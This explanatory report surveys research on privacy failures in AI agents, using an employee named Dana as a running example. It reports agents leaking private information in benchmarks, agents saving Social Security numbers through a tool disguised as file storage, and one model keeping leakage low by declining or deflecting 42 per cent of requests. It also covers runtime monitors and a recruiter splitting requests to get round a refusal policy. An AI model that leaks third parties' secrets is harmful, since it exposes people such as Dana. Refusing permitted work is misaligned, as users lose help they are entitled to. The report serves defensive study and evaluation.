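If an agent deletes what it learned after each task, one manager's suspicion about Dana won't appear in another manager's search a year later. Information about people's plans also goes out of date, which is another reason to delete it. The drawback is that users have to repeat themselves, and it would be tiresome to tell an assistant Dana's notice period again every day.

An agent that deletes past questions can't notice when the latest one completes a revealing set. In Patil and colleagues' tests, adding the history of questions to the list of sensitive combinations raised GPT-5's blocking rate from 76 to 92 per cent, but lowered the rate for Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, from 36 to 30 per cent. A reasonable compromise is to keep a restricted log of who asked about whom and to delete the answers. That log is also sensitive, because it shows which employees their managers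 have been investigating.

Deleting the original record may not help either. In incidents that Chen, Zhang and colleagues examined, AI services often still returned profiles based on posts people had deleted, sometimes with phone numbers. If Dana deletes a forum post, anyone who profiled her earlier may still have the conclusions they drew from it.

### Disclosure

Researchers have studied what agents disclose far more than what they collect or conclude, and agents have performed poorly. *Capable but Careless* tested 15 agents on AgentCIBench, a set of 117 everyday requests such as sending a colleague a status update. On average, the agents disclosed something inappropriate in 68 per cent of cases, and 12 of the 15 did so in more than half. These rates are higher than ordinary use would produce, because the researchers searched for scenarios that made other models leak. The comparison between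 agents is more reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the required information in 97 per cent of cases and leaked in 98 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.7 shared it in 81 per cent and leaked in 14 per cent.

A model can have a low leakage rate because it declines many requests. GPT-5.4 leaked in 19 per cent of all cases, but it declined or deflected 42 per cent of the requests. It leaked in 32 per cent of the requests it attempted.

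An agent's surroundings also affect what it discloses. *Got a Secret?* gave 2,533 agents invented human owners and let them post in simulated online communities for 25 days. A reply revealed private information 12.8 per cent of the time when it followed a leaking reply, and 1.6 per cent of the time otherwise. The researchers describe this as contagion, which is plausible, but some of the gap probably comes from differences in topic. More than 16 per cent of posts leaked in a community for introductions, and under 2 per cent in some technical ones, so leaking replies would tend to cluster even if no agent influenced another. In a follow-up experiment with one agent at a time, an instruction to keep information private cut GPT-5's leaking posts from 2,296 to 482, but GPT-4o's only from 2,624 to 2,102.

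Instructions did much better on AgentCIBench. One required the agent to name the recipient and what that recipient should receive before writing anything. Averaged over three models, it cut leakage on attempted tasks from 52 to 16 per cent and raised the share of tasks in which the agent included all the required information from 63 to 86 per cent. This instruction may have worked better because it told the agent what to work out, whereas a general request to respect privacy leaves the agent to guess. The agents in this part of the study also received all the relevant information at once and had to make only one disclosure, which is easier than staying careful through a long task.

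A separate model that censored each outgoing message was much less useful. It reduced leakage from 38 to 10 per cent of cases, but the share of messages containing everything required fell from 63 to 23 per cent. The filter had no information about the task, so it removed things the recipient needed.

Sometimes an agent has to reveal part of a secret to get anything done. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Albalak and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in negotiations of this kind, for instance over salaries or scarce computer chips. Even with explicit privacy instructions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed private information in 60 and 51 per cent of cases, respectively. Both models are now old, but the difficulty remains. If Dana's assistant negotiates a start date with a new employer, it can't keep her departure entirely secret.

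### Simulating what a recipient could deduce

*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google Research, tries to catch messages that leave out a secret but let the recipient work it out. It divides the work between agents that plan and an agent that carries out the plan.

In phase 0 (triage), an agent rates the sensitivity of each piece of information the task might need on a four-level scale. It should rate Dana's plan to resign as confidential. It also checks whether any information is about to move between contexts, such as from a family calendar into a work email.

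In Phase 1, the agent produces a plan. It breaks the task into steps and the information into the smallest useful pieces, and records whom each piece concerns, who created it and for what purpose. It also writes a profile of what each recipient already knows. Dana's colleague, for instance, knows that she was keen on the project and has no leave booked.

In Phase 2, the simulation, an agent combines what the message would say with what each recipient already knows, and checks whether that person could deduce anything sensitive. If the draft says that Dana "won't be around after May", her colleague could easily guess that she is resigning, so the system treats the resignation as disclosed even though the draft doesn't mention it. In the researchers' pilot study, a meeting agenda mentioned "remediation actions" and deviations from a procedure, which was enough to reveal a confidential audit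 to the manager under review.

In phase 3, another agent compares each piece of information, including anything the recipient could deduce, with the norms of the context it came from. It also checks the intermediate steps, because a web search can leak something that the final message leaves out.

In phase 4, the system decides whether to proceed, block the action or ask the user. Before asking, it tries omitting the problematic information, then making it vaguer, then masking it. Any revised plan goes back to phase 1. Dana's message might end up saying only that she can't take on the project.

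Finally, an executing agent receives the plan and a list of the information it may share. The software doesn't stop it from sharing more, so the list is a weaker safeguard than the gate in Privacy Conductor.

The researchers tested six models on 986 sequences of office tasks, 5,873 tasks in all. Each sequence contained secrets, including private career plans, and a hidden list of who was allowed to know them. A single leak counted as a failure for the whole sequence.

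| Model | Sequences without a leak, ordinary agent | With PrivacyFlow | Average task score (out of 1), ordinary agent | With PrivacyFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 82% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53% | 75% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 69% | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38% | 75% | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 59% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15% | 70% | 0.90 | 0.72 |

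This is a substantial improvement, and much larger than the researchers got from a general instruction to protect privacy, which made Gemini 3.8 Flash slightly worse. But task scores fell for every model. For GPT-5.4, the share of sequences with no leak and every task fully completed dropped from 27 to 19 per cent. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, PrivacyFlow repaired 382 leaks and introduced 57, but it also caused 240 new task failures, 201 of them on tasks where neither PrivacyFlow nor the ordinary agent leaked. The system also took almost four times as long.

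When PrivacyFlow leaked information, the error seldom began in the simulation. Of 200 failures the researchers traced, 63 per cent began in planning and 27 per cent in triage. The simulation can use only the information and the recipient profile that the planner gives it. In one failure, the phrase "medical hardship" seemed vague enough to send to a creditor, but the creditor was a hospital that could look up the patient's records.

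Asking the user for approval raised the scores further. GPT-5.4 asked on 89 per cent of tasks, and counting every approved request as a success raises the share of sequences that were private and at least half completed from 70 to 98 per cent. However, another model played the user and approved nearly everything. A real person asked that many questions would probably stop reading them.

PrivacyFlow blocks high-risk disclosures about third parties however useful they are, so it could stop Dana's assistant from passing on a colleague's secret. But the tests count only actions that change the user's apps or reach outsiders, so they would probably miss a report telling a manager that Dana is leaving. A developer could adapt the simulation by treating the user, here the manager, as a recipient and checking what they could deduce about Dana from the answer, though Staab and colleagues didn't test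 this.

### Training the model

Unlike PrivacyFlow, which makes an existing model reason in a set order, reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Lan's doctoral dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), describes training models on about 700 invented examples based on contextual integrity. Each example separates the details an agent may share for a task from those it may not. The training substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure without making the models less useful, and the improvement carried over to the PrivacyLens benchmark.

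Training can help where nobody has labelled the documents and Privacy Conductor therefore has nothing to enforce. But a trained model may still decide inconsistently, and nobody can correct it by editing one label. The two approaches work well together if a firm uses a gate for its own records and training for everything else. Neither would help Dana if the people who wrote the labels or examples thought managers were entitled to know who might resign. Lan's method could in principle teach an agent to decline such predictions, but the training examples would have to include subjects who aren't the user.

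### Acting on the result

A limit on action protects people from wrong conclusions as well as from correct ones the agent should never have reached. An employer could ban the use of predicted resignations in pay and promotion decisions, and require a second person to approve any decision an agent recommends. The second approval takes honest managers some time, and the ban is hard to enforce once a manager has read the report, because the manager will remember it and can easily find another reason to pass Dana over.

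Late limits are therefore a poor substitute for early ones. Late limits work best when the agent itself would take the action, because software can then hold an email or a change to a personnel record until someone approves it.

### Checking from outside

Someone also has to check that the limits work. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a tool that monitors an agent while it runs. Several language models read the provider's privacy policy and vote on how to turn it into formal rules about what the agent may collect, use, disclose and keep. Software on the user's computer then searches the agent's traffic for recognisable types of sensitive data, such as email addresses, and checks each use against the rules. It can display or block violations, and users can add their own rules.

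In one of the researchers' demonstrations, a user gives an agent a few details about a friend, Bob, and asks it to search for him and save a fuller contact profile. AudAgent allows the agent to collect and process Bob's data because the provider's policy permits it. It flags the agent only for sending Bob's email address to a search tool, which a rule added by the user forbids. AudAgent works as designed here, but it is checking a promise the provider made to its user, and Bob is a third party to whom no one has promised anything.

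A second test used American Social Security numbers. RIT's *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents*, an announcement from the researchers' university, says that agents running on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek did not refuse to handle them. It leaves out that all four agents tested refused to put a number into an openly labelled search tool. The failures came when the researchers disguised the search tool as one for saving files, and when the agent only had to save the number. It is reasonable for an agent to believe a tool's description, but the failures with the disguised tool are a good reason to check the traffic independently.

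AudAgent would have trouble with a sentence such as "Dana will probably leave by June", because the sentence contains no number or address to detect and the policy may not mention inferences. Zheng and colleagues let users forbid combinations of data that reveal something sensitive, but in Dana's case the user is her manager. To protect her, an auditor would need permission from the employer or the provider to inspect the agent's searches and conclusions.

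### A recruiter's request

Suppose a recruiter whose client competes with Dana's firm asks an agent which of the firm's engineers are about to leave. Recruiters have a legitimate interest in people who might want a new job, so refusing everything would be excessive. The decisions below are one reasonable policy, based on what people expect when they publish a professional profile.

| Request | Decision | What the agent does |
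|---|---|---|
| Find engineers at the firm who have worked on battery design | Pass | Searches professional profiles and company pages |
| Write to Dana about her conference talk and ask whether she would consider a new job | Pass | Drafts the message without suggesting that she is leaving |
| Estimate how many engineers leave firms like this each year | Pass | Uses published totals |
| Say which engineers are about to leave | Narrow | Lists those who have publicly said they are open to offers, without scoring anyone else |
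| Find out everything about Dana before a phone call | Narrow | Summarises her work history from pages under her own name |
| Find out who is behind anonymous complaints about the firm | Refuse | Doesn't match the accounts to engineers |
| Find engineers who may want to move because of illness, pregnancy or debt | Refuse | Doesn't infer any of these |
| Tell the firm which of its engineers are looking for work | Refuse | Sends nothing to the employer |

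The narrowed answer to the original question omits engineers who intend to leave but have told nobody, and a recruiter would especially like to reach them before competitors do. The agent could score everyone at the firm by their public signals, but as the earlier calculation showed, many of those it flagged would be staying. The recruiter can instead write to engineers with the right experience and ask about their plans. That takes longer, but it lets Dana decide what to say.

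The narrowed answer uses each control. The agent's operator verifies that the recruiter isn't working for Dana's employer. The search software allows searches of professional sites but not forums. The agent may report what people have said about their availability but may not add a probability, and it deletes the list when the vacancy closes. It can message the engineers but not their employer, and the recruiter approves each message first.

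Recruiters are most likely to get round this policy by splitting the request. The recruiter could ask who at the firm has rewritten a profile this month, then who has connected with other recruiters, then who has a new certificate. The agent might answer each question, and the recruiter could then combine the answers in a spreadsheet. To prevent this, the agent would have to keep a history of the questions and recognise that they add up to the list it declined to write. Patil and colleagues' defenders found this difficult. Dana's manager could also get round the policy by opening an account as a recruiter. Verification would stop a careless manager, but probably not one who pays a real recruiter to ask.

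An assessor can test these limits with an invented firm on a closed network. The test should include the original question, the same question under another name, the split version, and a false recruiter, alongside ordinary recruiting tasks that the agent should complete. The assessor should separately report how many predictions the agent wrongly gives and how many legitimate requests it wrongly refuses, so that an agent can't score well by refusing everything.
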